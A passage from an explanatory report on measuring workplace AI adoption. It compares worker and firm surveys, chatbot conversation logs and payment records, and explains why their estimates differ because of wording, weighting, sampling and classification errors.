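A better test would compare the two surveys within groups, such as levels of education. In HTOPS, 75% of AI users with a bachelor's degree had used it in the last week, compared with 59% of those with no more than a high-school education. If the share of all workers who used AI in the last week matched the RPS at each level of education, offsetting errors would be a much less likely explanation, because they would have to cancel out in every group.

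The agreement on daily use is more convincing because it involves four surveys with different samples and questions. People who use AI every day are unlikely to forget it, even without a list of tasks to remind them. But the definition of "daily" varies slightly between surveys. In the RPS, it means every workday in the previous week, while in Gallup's survey, it means a usual habit.

### Before comparing two surveys

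Adoption rates depend partly on who is included in the denominator. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) has the subtitle "half of employed AI users now use it for work". Among employed people who had used AI in the past week for any purpose, 51% used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. About half of all adults had used AI that week. If the same was true of employed people, the 51% represents roughly a quarter of all workers.

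Even surveys from the same organization can give different rates because their questions are worded differently. Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* reports that in September 2025, 21% of workers said at least some of their work was done with AI. Five months later, Pew found 38%. The RPS rate rose by only six points over about the same period, so most of the 17-point difference at Pew probably comes from the wording. The September questionnaire introduced AI as something that can "collect data, make decisions and complete tasks" (Pew Research Center 2025). A worker who asks a chatbot to check a paragraph may well say they use one for tasks at work but hesitate to say that AI does some of their work.

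HTOPS results from June 2025 and March 2026 also can't be meaningfully compared, because the earlier survey asked about households and the later one about workers' own jobs. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that 57% of adults in June 2025 said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, and 20.9% reported household use as an assistant for work. Compared with the 55% of workers in March 2026, AI use would appear to have stalled by the first measure and almost tripled by the second.

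Small changes to the wording or order of questions can also affect adoption rates. When Epoch AI started a monthly survey in October 2026, it replaced "past week" with "past 7 days" and made other edits, which it warns may affect the answers. In their March 2026 wave, Hartley and colleagues began asking everyone how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI before asking whether they used it. That could make some people less willing to say they use it.

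Even surveys that keep their questions the same can show conflicting trends. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) compares several of these surveys and finds that self-reported use has generally risen, but that some recent workplace results show a reversal. Hartley and colleagues measured a decline in late 2025, in the same months that the RPS recorded its fastest growth. They link the decline to falling Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini", but searches are a poor guide to use at work because regular users open the app or a bookmark.

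The surveys conflicted again in the summer of 2026.

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS, any use for job | 40.7% | 43.4% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Gallup, a few times a year or more | 46% | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| Gallup, a few times a week or more | – | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| Gallup, daily | – | 13% | 15% | 16% |

Gallup's margin of error in February was 0.9 points. If its later samples were about as large, the rise from 52% to 53% may be noise, but a five-point fall would have been obvious. Frequent and daily use did not fall either. Fewer users than usual may have happened to answer the August wave of the RPS, or something may have changed in how Qualtrics recruited respondents. Either is a likelier explanation for the August drop than workers switching from chatbots to AI features in other software, which they might call "AI" but not "generative AI". It would be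 surprising if millions of them had done so in three months.

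## Why surveys of firms and surveys of workers disagree

Allen compares three figures for late 2025 that measure different things: 18% of firms used AI (BTOS), 41% of workers used generative AI (RPS), and 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that used AI (SBU). So all three could in principle be true at once.

Suppose an economy has 1,000 firms and 20,000 workers, divided by firm size as in the United States. The 950 firms with fewer than 50 employees have 5,320 workers, and the other 50 firms have 14,680. All 50 of the larger firms use AI, and so do 130 of the smaller ones, which have 920 workers. So 18% of firms (180) use AI, and they employ 78% of workers (15,600). If half of those workers use a chatbot themselves, along with 400 people at the remaining firms, then 41% of workers (8,200) are users.

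However, this example depends on every firm with 50 or more employees using AI, and the BTOS results are far from that. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that only about 30% of firms with at least 250 employees said they used AI over the winter of 2025–26. The BTOS and the SBU therefore disagree about which firms use AI, as well as counting firms differently.

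### How the Census Bureau asks firms

Each year the Census Bureau draws a new BTOS sample and divides it into six panels of about 200,000 businesses. The panels take turns, so each business receives the online questionnaire every 12 weeks. The sample covers businesses with employees but excludes government, farms, religious organizations and private households (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). The BTOS therefore leaves out many people the RPS counts as workers, such as public school teachers and freelancers without staff.

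A company with branches across the country sends one answer for all of them. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies were unwilling to give the Census Bureau contacts for individual branches.

The survey is voluntary, and the response rate fell from about 16% in the winter of 2023–24 to about 10% two years later. The Bureau adjusts its weights for nonresponse by state, sector and size, but it groups all firms with 20 or more employees together. The adjustment cannot correct the estimated rate of AI use if firms that use AI are more likely to answer than similar firms that don't. That risk is probably smaller than in a survey about AI, since most of the 24 questions are about topics such as revenue, hiring and demand.

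From September 2023, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. Allen notes that the Bureau chose this conservative wording to capture significant use. Bonney and colleagues (2024) warned that the results might miss incidental use and AI embedded in other companies' products. Goldschlag notes that uses such as making marketing materials, organizing tax records or brainstorming ideas for new products also fall outside production.

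### One series in three pieces

The Bureau has since changed the question twice. The national rates below come from Bonney and colleagues (2024), Goldschlag, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which dates each reading by the two weeks it covers.

| Question | First reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% (September 2023) | 10% (September 2025) |
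| AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% (November 3–16, 2025) | 24.6% (September 21–October 4, 2026) |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2% (October 5–18, 2026) | 25.0% (October 19–November 1, 2026) |

A government shutdown stopped data collection for six weeks, and the survey resumed with the new question. Under the old wording, the rate had risen by 3.9 points in a year, so real growth probably explains less than one point of the jump from 10% to 17.3%. The Bureau would have had to ask both questions at the same time to measure the effect of the new wording exactly.

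Without an overlap, anyone who wants one continuous series has to guess how to adjust the old figures. Multiplying the 4.6% rate of early 2024 by 1.73, the ratio of the two readings, gives 8.0%, while adding the 7.3-point difference between them gives 11.9%. The adjustment would also have to vary by industry, since Allen finds that the new wording raised the rate by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing.

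The second change followed an executive order on terminology. The question is now about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison shows that the examples changed too, with uses such as generative software for marketing, product design or coding replacing machine learning and voice recognition.

The new name seems to have made little difference so far. If the rate had kept rising by half a point per round, as it did from July, the two latest readings would have been 25.1% and 25.6%. The actual readings were 0.9 and 0.6 points lower, but a single round of 20,000 responses has a margin of error of at least 0.6 points. An unfamiliar term might also lower the rate while more familiar examples raise it, and two readings are too few to separate those effects.

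The middle part of the series, which has 24 readings of the same question, is the best evidence on the trend. The share of firms using AI rose by more than seven percentage points in under 11 months. It kept rising through August and September 2026, after the RPS had recorded a fall in use by workers. This casts doubt on that fall, though less than Gallup's figures do, because a firm still counts as a user if only some of its staff stop using AI.

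Firms have also predicted their own adoption fairly well. Goldschlag finds that the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months predicted the faster growth of early 2025. In November 2025, firms' answers implied that the adoption rate would rise about four percentage points over the next six months, and it rose 3.3.

### The European list of technologies

Even the broader question may miss a lot. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey of technology use that reached 157,000 firms in 2025. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compare it with the BTOS. Instead of asking about AI in general, it asks firms which of eight technologies they use:

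- analysis of written language
- conversion of speech into text or other machine-readable form
- generation of text, speech or code
- generation of pictures, video or sound
- recognition of objects or people in images
- machine learning for data analysis
- automation of workflows or help with decisions
- machines that move autonomously, such as robots and drones

A firm that selects at least one of the listed technologies counts as an AI user and then reports what it uses AI for. In early 2025, 20% of EU firms used at least one of the technologies, but only 4% used AI in production. Among AI-using firms, the most common purpose was marketing or sales (35%), followed by business administration (31%), accounting (23%) and production (21%), according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

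At that time, 7% of US firms used AI in production according to the BTOS. Bick and colleagues used the relationship between the two measures across European countries to project that 34% of US firms used AI for any purpose. The same method gives 45.4% for autumn 2025, when the BTOS rate was 10%, so each extra point of production use adds almost four points to the projection. The 34% estimate is safer because the 45.4% estimate extends the relationship beyond the range observed in Europe, where the highest production rate was Sweden's 9%.

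When the Census Bureau later asked firms whether they used AI in any business function, 17% said yes, half the share the economists had projected for the beginning of the year. The earlier question's wording, "in producing goods or services", explains why the old rate was so low, but something else must explain the rest of the gap.

Bick and colleagues find a similar gap between the European survey and the BTOS when they leave firms with fewer than 10 employees out of the BTOS, as the European survey does. Firm size therefore probably matters less than the European survey's list of technologies, which prompts respondents much as the task list in HTOPS does. In the winter of 2023–24, the Bureau added a supplement to the BTOS that listed 18 specific technologies, and it produced higher rates than the standard question. The European survey also asks about current use rather than use in the past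 two weeks, and it is meant for the person in charge of information technology.

Allen suggests that BTOS respondents may still have had "more material or extensive" use in mind after the change because of how the Bureau had previously framed the question. A change of sample allows a rough test of this. The sample that had seen the old question was due to finish in late July 2026, and businesses in it can't be sampled again for at least a year. If the earlier framing was still holding down the reported rate of AI use, the rate should have jumped with the new sample. It rose from 21.5% to 21.8%, an ordinary change between rounds.

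The projection could also be too high. The European questionnaire's examples of use in "production or service processes" are predictive maintenance, detection of defective products, drones and assembly robots. A consultancy that drafts client reports with ChatGPT is producing a service, so it could have said yes to the old US question, but it would be unlikely to think the European examples described its use. If many US firms were like this, the 7% already included use that European firms report under other headings, and scaling it up by the European relationship overstates the total.

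### From firms to employees

Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but provide only 26.6% of jobs. Firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and provide 56.2%. Both averages use the same formula, but with different shares:

Average rate = sum over size classes of (share of the class × rate of the class)

The table combines shares from Allen with BTOS rates from Willison, averaged over the six rounds to October 4, 2026. For the smallest class, it uses the simple average of four narrower classes, whose rates are all between 21.1% and 23.8%.

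| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI | Points added to firm average | Points added to employment average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% | 21.5 | 6.0 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All firms | 100% | 100% | – | 23.1 | 34.2 |

Weighting by employment raises the rate from 23% to 34% and makes it depend much more on the largest firms. If every firm with 250 or more employees started using AI, the firm average would rise by half a point and the employment average by 33 points. The firm-weighted series could therefore stay almost flat while AI reached most of the workforce. It has risen partly because small firms have also adopted AI, though they did so late. In the first months under the new wording, the U.S. Census Bureau's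 *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found a significant increase only among firms with at least 20 employees.

Four size classes are too coarse to show the full effect, because the top class, 250 or more employees, includes both a regional furniture maker and Walmart. For November 2025 to January 2026, the Census Bureau weighted each firm's answer by its own employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% weighted by employment. The weighted figure is higher than the rate in any size class, the highest of which was about 30%, so the very largest firms must have used AI more than the rest of the top class. The same pattern appeared in early 2024, when about 7% of firms in that class used AI but those firms employed about 9% of its workers.

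If employment weighting still added 14 points in October 2026, about 39% of the workforce covered by the BTOS worked at firms that used AI. If it still raised the rate by the same proportion, the share was about 44%.

### What separates the Census Bureau from the executives

Weighting raises the BTOS rate for late 2025 from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the SBU's 78%. Allen expects the difference in samples, combined with higher adoption at large firms, to drive a considerable share of the gap. On these figures, the two together account for about a quarter of it.

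The table sets the three firm surveys side by side.

| | BTOS | European survey | SBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Nobody specified | Head of IT, or owner of a small firm | Senior executive |
| Question | General, with examples | Eight technologies | Seven categories of technology |
| Firms | All sizes | 10 or more employees | Nearly half have 100 or more employees |
| Headline rate | Firm-weighted | Firm-weighted | Employment-weighted |
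| Result in 2025 | 18% (December) | 20% (first quarter) | 78% (November) |

Without employment weights, the SBU's rate drops from 78% to 69.4%. Even the unweighted rate does not describe the average US firm, because large firms are far more common among the 1,032 responses to the SBU's AI questions than in the population. For a fairer comparison, the October 2026 BTOS rates in the table can be weighted by the SBU's sample shares, which would give a BTOS average of 30.5%. That is 39 points below the SBU's unweighted rate, even though the BTOS figures are 11 months more recent. The remaining gap must come from how questions are asked, who is asked and what respondents count as use.

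The SBU's list of technologies includes robotics and autonomous vehicles. A factory owner with a robotic arm might select "robotics" in the SBU and still tell the Census Bureau that the business doesn't use AI. Counting only firms that generate text with large language models lowers the SBU's rate to 54%, which removes 24 of the 46 points between the surveys. This overstates the effect of the SBU's broader list, because the BTOS rate of 32% still includes firms that use only other kinds of AI. The broader list cannot explain the remaining 22 points.

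Some BTOS respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI. In testing, Bonney and colleagues (2024) found that staff with financial or accounting roles were sometimes unfamiliar with the company's technical plans and correctly chose "do not know". About 10 to 11% of respondents did so in late 2025. They stay in the total, so they effectively count as non-users. Leaving them out would raise the firm rate from 18% to about 20%, and counting all of them as users would raise it to only 28 or 29%. These figures don't account for respondents who wrongly believe their firm doesn't use AI, and nobody has counted them.

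German data allow a better test of both explanations. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, using the SBU for the US part. Their adoption rate for German firms was 65%, compared with 26% in the European survey. As Bick and colleagues point out, the two surveys ask very similar adoption questions, and the European survey asks people who should know what technology their firm uses. Neither the lack of a list nor uninformed respondents can therefore explain much of the 39-point gap. Firm size must account for some of it, because the executive survey's rate is employment-weighted.

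A low threshold for what counts as use is a better explanation. More than two thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed regularly use AI themselves, but for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten say it has had no impact on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Many of the firms these executives report as users may therefore use AI very little.

The order of the questions could further lower the threshold for saying that a firm uses AI. Bick and colleagues note that executives answer a question about their own AI use before the one about their firm. A chief executive who has just reported asking ChatGPT to polish a speech will find it odd to say that the firm does not use text generation. In the BTOS, the AI question appears in a questionnaire about revenue and staffing, which may make respondents think of systems the business has bought or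 built. Bick and colleagues suggest dropping the personal question to see whether the rate falls. Dropping it for a random half of the sample would be enough. Until that is tested, the 78% is best read as the share of the workforce at firms where an executive knows of even slight AI use.

### Use that employers do not know of

An employee can use generative AI without the firm having adopted it. If a junior accountant at a 12-person practice summarizes tax rules with a free chatbot and tells nobody, the RPS counts the accountant as a user, but the owner truthfully reports no AI use to the BTOS. A firm can also use AI when its employees don't. A hotel may install software that answers guests' questions on its website, which makes the hotel an AI user even if no employee types a prompt.

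To separate the two, the Census Bureau added a second supplement to the BTOS between November 2025 and February 2026. It asked about AI use in 15 business functions and, separately, about workers' use of AI for their tasks. About 117,000 businesses responded. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms (41% weighted by employment), while 18% of firms (32% weighted by employment) used it in a business function. At least 5% of firms, with at least 9% of employees, therefore reported use by workers but not in a business function. Some firms reported only the reverse, so fewer than 18% reported both. A longer reference period may explain part of the difference, since Bick and colleagues describe the supplement as covering six months, compared with two weeks for the standard question.

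The employment-weighted 41% happens to equal the share of workers who used generative AI in the RPS that November, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. The BTOS figure is the share of employees at firms where at least some workers use AI. For it to include all the RPS users, every employee of those firms would have to use generative AI. If only half did, they would make up about 20% of the workforce. The other users would have to be in government or self-employment, which the BTOS doesn't cover, or at firms whose respondents reported no use by workers.

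Unreported use probably explains much of the disagreement, although the RPS may also overstate adoption. In a survey of firms, one person answers for a company that may have thousands of employees, and can report only the use they know about. Allen cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which a considerable number of employees used AI without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments. Allen doubts that this "shadow AI" still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report such high adoption.

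That argument is convincing for the SBU's 78%, which is well above the 41% of workers who use generative AI. It is weaker for the 54% of workers at firms that use large language models, which is closer to what the RPS measures. If all the users worked at those firms, three quarters of the firms' employees would have to use generative AI. That share seems too high for companies that also employ drivers, cleaners and warehouse staff, so some users probably work at firms whose executives don't know about their use or don't count it.

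The supplement also shows why the original BTOS question found so little AI use. Bonney and colleagues (2026) report that among firms using AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Production is one of the functions where these firms are least likely to use it, and 57% of them use it in three or fewer functions.

Firms and workers give similar answers about what workers do with generative AI. In firms' answers, writing or editing is the most common use at 85%, followed by searching for information or technical help at 50% and analyzing documents at 47%. The two kinds of survey therefore seem to detect the same activities, even if their estimates of how common those activities are differ.

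AI's effect on jobs may depend on whether firms or their workers adopt it. Only 2% of firms in the supplement reported a decrease in employment because of AI. Such decreases were more common at firms that used AI in more functions or had invested more in adapting their operations to it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* controls for those two factors and finds no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for their own tasks. These are correlations among a small number of firms, and a company that already planned to shrink might have automated for that reason.

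## Measuring use from chat logs and payment records

Surveys depend on what workers remember and what executives know. AI companies can instead measure use from their servers' records of what people type. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all published statistics about work drawn from these logs. Ramp, an expense management company, publishes an index of firms that pay for AI.

### From a conversation to a statistic

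The AI companies start with a sample of conversations and have a language model match each one to a work activity in O*NET, the database used for the RPS task questions. If 50,000 out of a million conversations match a task, its chat share is 5%. An occupation's share is the sum of its tasks' shares.

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched over four million conversations with Claude to occupational tasks in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, which became the first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index. Software development and writing together made up nearly half of all use. About 36% of occupations had some use in at least a quarter of their tasks.

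*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) covers 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. These came from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google's search engine, and the API, which lets other programs send requests to Gemini. Software first deleted personal information and separated work from private use. Gemini then summarized each conversation, and another program grouped similar summaries into clusters and discarded any cluster with fewer than 10 users. Finally, Gemini matched each remaining work cluster to an occupation and one of its tasks.

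To check the results, the researchers had Gemini write 16,050 artificial work conversations, each about a known task, and put them through the same steps. Gemini chose the right one of 23 broad occupation groups for 72% of clusters, the right occupation for 42% and the right one of 18,797 tasks for 23%. These figures may overstate accuracy, because Gemini wrote the conversations it later classified, or understate it, because some conversations fit another task equally well. Many errors confused similar jobs, such as management and business or finance, so totals for broad groups are more reliable than rankings of tasks.

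### Separating work from private use

The four companies differ in what they count as one use and in how they separate work from everything else.

| Company | Latest task data | One use | Work and private use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June 2026 edition | A whole conversation | Claude labels it work, personal or coursework |
| OpenAI | February 2026 release | A single message | A model labels it work-related or not |
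| Microsoft | 2025 study | A whole conversation | Apparently not separated |
| Google | April 2026 sample | A conversation or an API request | Gemini sorts out work first |

Anthropic (2026) introduced its labels in the January edition of its index. Claude assigns them by answering questions about anonymized transcripts. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) covers a single week in February. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) switched to continuous sampling and found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends.

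OpenAI's method comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues. Bick and colleagues explain that the method classifies each message separately, using the ten messages before it as context. OpenAI has published newer figures under the name OpenAI Signals.

For *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft sorted Bing Copilot conversations by the user's goal and, separately, by what the AI did. If a user asks why a printer has jammed, the user's goal is to repair equipment and the AI's action is to give technical advice. Some of what the study counts as work activity may be private. A shopper comparing washing machines at home looks much like an employee doing the O*NET activity "obtain information about goods or services", one of the largest categories in the Microsoft data.

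Google counts a task as work only if it is part of a person's current job, which excludes studying and job hunting. By that definition, work makes up 14% of conversations in the Gemini app and AI Mode, and nearly 99% of API requests.

The 14% is uncertain because the program that separates work from private use makes errors. In Google's test, it was right 93.7% of the time, on a sample where half of the conversations were about work. In real use most conversations are private, so private ones mislabelled as work can make up a large part of the work total. Suppose 880 out of 10,000 real conversations are about work and the program mislabels 6.3% of each kind. It would correctly label about 825 of the work conversations and mislabel about 575 of the 9,120 private ones as work, for a total of 1,400, or 14%. The true share would then be about 9%, and four in ten conversations counted as work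 would be private. If the program's only errors were labelling work conversations as private, the true share would be 16%.

Google also estimates that between 135 and 260 million people a month use these two products for work, by multiplying its user numbers by the share of conversations that are about work. That treats a share of conversations as a share of people. If every user asked one work question for every six private ones, work would make up 14% of conversations, but every user would be using AI for work.

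### Why chat shares don't measure workers or hours

Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as a product of three things:

Chats about a task = amount of the task people do × share of it they do with AI × chats they need each time

A task can have a large share of chats because it is common, because many people use AI for it, or because it takes several attempts. Chat logs alone do not show which reason applies. Counting conversations also gives a ten-second question the same weight as a two-hour session.

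Suppose 100 travel agents use a chatbot mostly for quick facts, while 100 data analysts use it for long sessions.

| In one week | Travel agents | Data analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use it | 30 | 60 |
| Chats per user | 40 | 5 |
| Minutes per chat | 1.5 | 48 |
| Total chats | 1,200 | 300 |
| Total hours of use | 30 | 240 |
| Share of chats | 80% | 20% |
| Share of hours of use | 11% | 89% |

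The travel agents rank above the analysts by number of chats, although half as many travel agents use the chatbot and they spend an eighth as much time on it. Counting messages, as OpenAI does, could reverse the order. If a travel agent's chat has two messages and an analyst's has 20, the analysts send 71% of the messages.

Adding 1,000 travel agents who never use a chatbot would reduce the occupation's adoption rate from 30% to under 3% but leave every occupation's share of chats unchanged. If half of the analysts switched to another company's product, analysts' share of chats in this log would fall from 20% to 11%, even if they used AI as much as before. The original OpenAI and Anthropic studies also left out employer accounts, which presumably account for much of the use for work.

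Real conversations vary at least as much as those in the example. In the June edition, Anthropic measures them in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Work conversations that produce an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median, so the app conversations use more than 15 times as many tokens as the explanation. Tokens don't measure a person's time either, since a model can write thousands of lines of code while the user is away.

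Iscenko and colleagues report AI use in occupations that employ 88% of American workers, counting an occupation once at least 50 Gemini users anywhere in the world have had conversations that match it. This figure doesn't measure the share of workers who use AI, which could be 10% or 70%.

### Whose chats they are

People who use a particular chatbot differ from the workforce as a whole. In *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those by business customers, but 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation jobs make up 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations.

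More data from the same product would not correct this. A log of a billion Claude conversations would describe Claude's users precisely, but it would contain no data on people who have never used Claude, such as a cook who doesn't use it at work or at home.

The bias matters because economists use chat shares to study whether AI reduces employment. In one such study, Yin and Ogut changed only the source of the chats. With the first release of consumer data from Claude, occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher had employment 0.12 percentage points lower. With the latest release, the difference was 0.22 points. With data from business customers, the estimated effect became positive.

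One correction is to divide each occupation's score by its over-representation in the chats, which is 32 ÷ 3.4, or about 9.4, for computer and mathematical jobs. This reduced the estimated employment effect by 93% for Anthropic's data and by 42% for Microsoft's, whose users more closely resemble the general workforce.

However, the correction relies on occupations inferred from the content of chats, which may not be the users' own. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic found that 23% worked in management, although only 4% of sessions matched management tasks. Management makes up 7% of US employment, so managers appear under-represented among Claude's users in the session data but over-represented by a factor of more than three in the survey. The survey is also imperfect, because it leaves out infrequent users and people chose whether to answer. But a simple explanation for the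 gap is that managers also use Claude for tasks outside management, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula.

### Comparing chats with the RPS

Bick and colleagues tested chat data against the RPS by calculating a comparable share for each task in both sources. In the RPS, this is the number of workers who reported using generative AI for the task, divided by the sum of those numbers across all tasks. They then compared the shares of 332 groups of tasks.

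| | RPS | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the RPS | – | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Rank correlation with the RPS | – | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Largest task's share of use | 4.1% | 15.1% | 16.7% | 23.2% |
| Ten largest tasks' share | 22.2% | 53.0% | 46.0% | 60.8% |

The three sets of chat data correlate only slightly more strongly with each other than with the survey. Their pairwise correlations range from 0.08 (Anthropic and Microsoft) to 0.38 (OpenAI and Anthropic).

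The rank correlations, which compare only the order of the tasks, are considerably higher. The order of tasks by AI use is moderately similar in the chats and the survey answers, which differ mainly in a few very large categories. In each comparison with the RPS, a single task accounts for at least half of the sum of squared differences.

The task "edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT messages but 0.1% of generative AI use in the RPS, the most striking difference in the OpenAI comparison. O*NET lists this task for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers, because for most jobs it includes editing in a larger task, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents.

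A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to shorten a contract clause is, in O*NET's terms, drafting a legal document. But the message usually doesn't show that the user is a lawyer, so the program that classifies it labels the task as editing. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help with data. In O*NET, that request belongs under "research topics in area of expertise", but a program could easily label it "analyze data to identify trends", which isn't on O*NET's list of tasks for economics professors.

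By contrast, the task "direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures" is part of the occupations of 43% of workers and has the largest share of AI use in the RPS, but its share is no more than 0.2% in any of the chat data. Managers presumably ask for an agenda or a budget summary without mentioning that they are directing operations.

These errors carry over when researchers add up tasks by occupation, because the lawyer's editing counts towards occupations whose task lists include editing. Bick and colleagues therefore think occupation shares from chat data are likely to be inaccurate. They note that a July 2026 OpenAI report by Chin and Richmond now labels tasks shared by many occupations, such as editing, as generic instead of assigning them to particular occupations.

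Classification errors explain only part of the disagreement. If programs only confused similar tasks, combining the tasks into broader groups should remove most of it. With nine groups instead of 332, the correlation with the RPS rises to 0.58 for OpenAI's data and 0.56 for Anthropic's, but only to 0.20 for Microsoft's. Differences in who uses each product probably explain some of the rest, and private use may help explain why Microsoft's data correlate so weakly.

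The RPS is also an imperfect benchmark for the chat data, because its short task lists miss much everyday writing and it counts every task equally, however long it takes. When respondents in earlier waves reported basic activities instead of O*NET tasks, writing ranked first, as it does in the ChatGPT data.

Bick and colleagues also compared survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026 with Anthropic's March 2025 data release. Yin and Ogut count five releases with data up to February 2026, so a comparison over the same months is possible and might give a different correlation.

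### What logs show better than surveys

Logs record what people did, so they avoid the memory errors that affect survey answers about time. They also include uses that a worker would not think to mention. Iscenko and colleagues found car mechanics and industrial mechanics using Gemini to interpret test results, trace electrical faults and check machinery for wear, often with photos. A survey with 20 or 30 mechanics could easily miss these uses.

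Chat logs are large enough to show changes over days or hours. Anthropic reports that on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The RPS, which is quarterly, would not show this peak. The same records show that work conversations shift towards tasks from better-paid occupations on nights and weekends. They also show that 20% of work conversations produce a document or report, compared with 7% that produce an email draft.

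Companies can collect data quickly but still take months to publish it. Google released its April sample in late July. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic still listed its index as last updated on June 26, although the RPS had produced results for August. Companies also change their methods, as Anthropic did in June when it introduced a new sampling system, so differences between editions may not reflect changes in use.

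Logs are most useful together with a survey. Bick and colleagues show that if every task needs the same number of chats, generative AI's effect on total productivity equals the share of work people do with it times the average gain across chats. If that average gain is 25%, productivity rises by 2.5% when people do a tenth of their work with AI, and by 5% when they do a fifth. Researchers can use logs to see how AI use divides between tasks, but they need a survey that includes non-users to measure the share of all work done with AI.

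### Payments for AI

The Ramp AI Index uses the spending records of Ramp's customers to measure the share of these businesses with paid subscriptions to AI models, platforms or tools. According to Goldschlag, the share was 6.6% at the beginning of 2023, 26% in January 2025 and 48% in February 2026. In February 2026, 18% of firms in the BTOS used AI.

A payment is good evidence of a purchase, and it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the word "AI". But the index leaves out free accounts, subscriptions employees pay for themselves and AI features included in other software. It also counts firms that pay for licenses nobody uses, and it treats a 200-employee company with one $20 subscription the same as a company that buys a license for every employee.

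Apart from these problems, Ramp's customers are not typical of US businesses. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 60% of them are technology firms, that 70% of those firms pay for AI, and that 15% of the other customers do. The index would be 48%. If technology firms made up only 10% of all businesses and the same payment rates held, the national rate would be 20.5%, close to the BTOS figure. The mix of customers alone could therefore produce the gap. Goldschlag argues that without reweighting, such data cannot show the national trend either, since the index can rise just because Ramp signs up more technology firms.

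Reweighting by industry would help only if Ramp's customers resembled other firms in the same industry. Goldschlag's more ambitious proposal is for AI companies to share lists of their business customers with the statistical agencies. The agencies could match these lists to records covering nearly all employers and see which firms pay for AI, how large they are and how their employment changes. The Census Bureau also plans to ask about spending on AI in the 2025 wave of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, but the survey's results come out slowly, and by mid-2026 only those for 2023 were available.

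Even complete spending data would not be enough to measure how many hours workers use AI. A monthly license costs the same whether an employee uses it for five minutes or all day. When firms pay by the token, the bill depends on how much text the model processes, so an agent that runs overnight can cost more than a team's daytime questions.

### Records from workplace software

Logs from an employer's own software could solve two problems with consumer logs. The employer knows each user's job title, so nobody has to guess it from the text, and it knows how many employees never use the tool. But very little of this evidence is public. Google's study excludes both Google Workspace (its office software) and its Gemini product for businesses.

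*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's own figures to compare the hours that AI agents and employees worked. By August 2026, interactive agents were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked. That would be an "assisted-hours share" of 600%, so the ratio doesn't measure people's time. Even among non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the work week. Anthropic is also far from a typical employer, since it makes the software.

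Software can record a person's activity more directly, by counting the minutes in which they type, click or scroll. This would still miss the time a lawyer spends checking a printed chatbot draft, and it would count the time someone spends scrolling through a chat during a phone call. But these errors differ from the ones people make when recalling their use, so comparing activity records with people's recollections would be informative.

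Anthropic already has much of the data needed to compare the time people report with the time they actually spend. It has linked its survey answers to the same people's sessions, and it records their active minutes on chat. The June edition uses those minutes only to compare women with men, and finds that women spend more active time on chat than men in similar occupations. If Anthropic also asked these users how long they had used Claude for work the previous week, it could estimate how far they over- or underestimate their time, at least for those who use no other AI product.

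## Comparing worker use across countries

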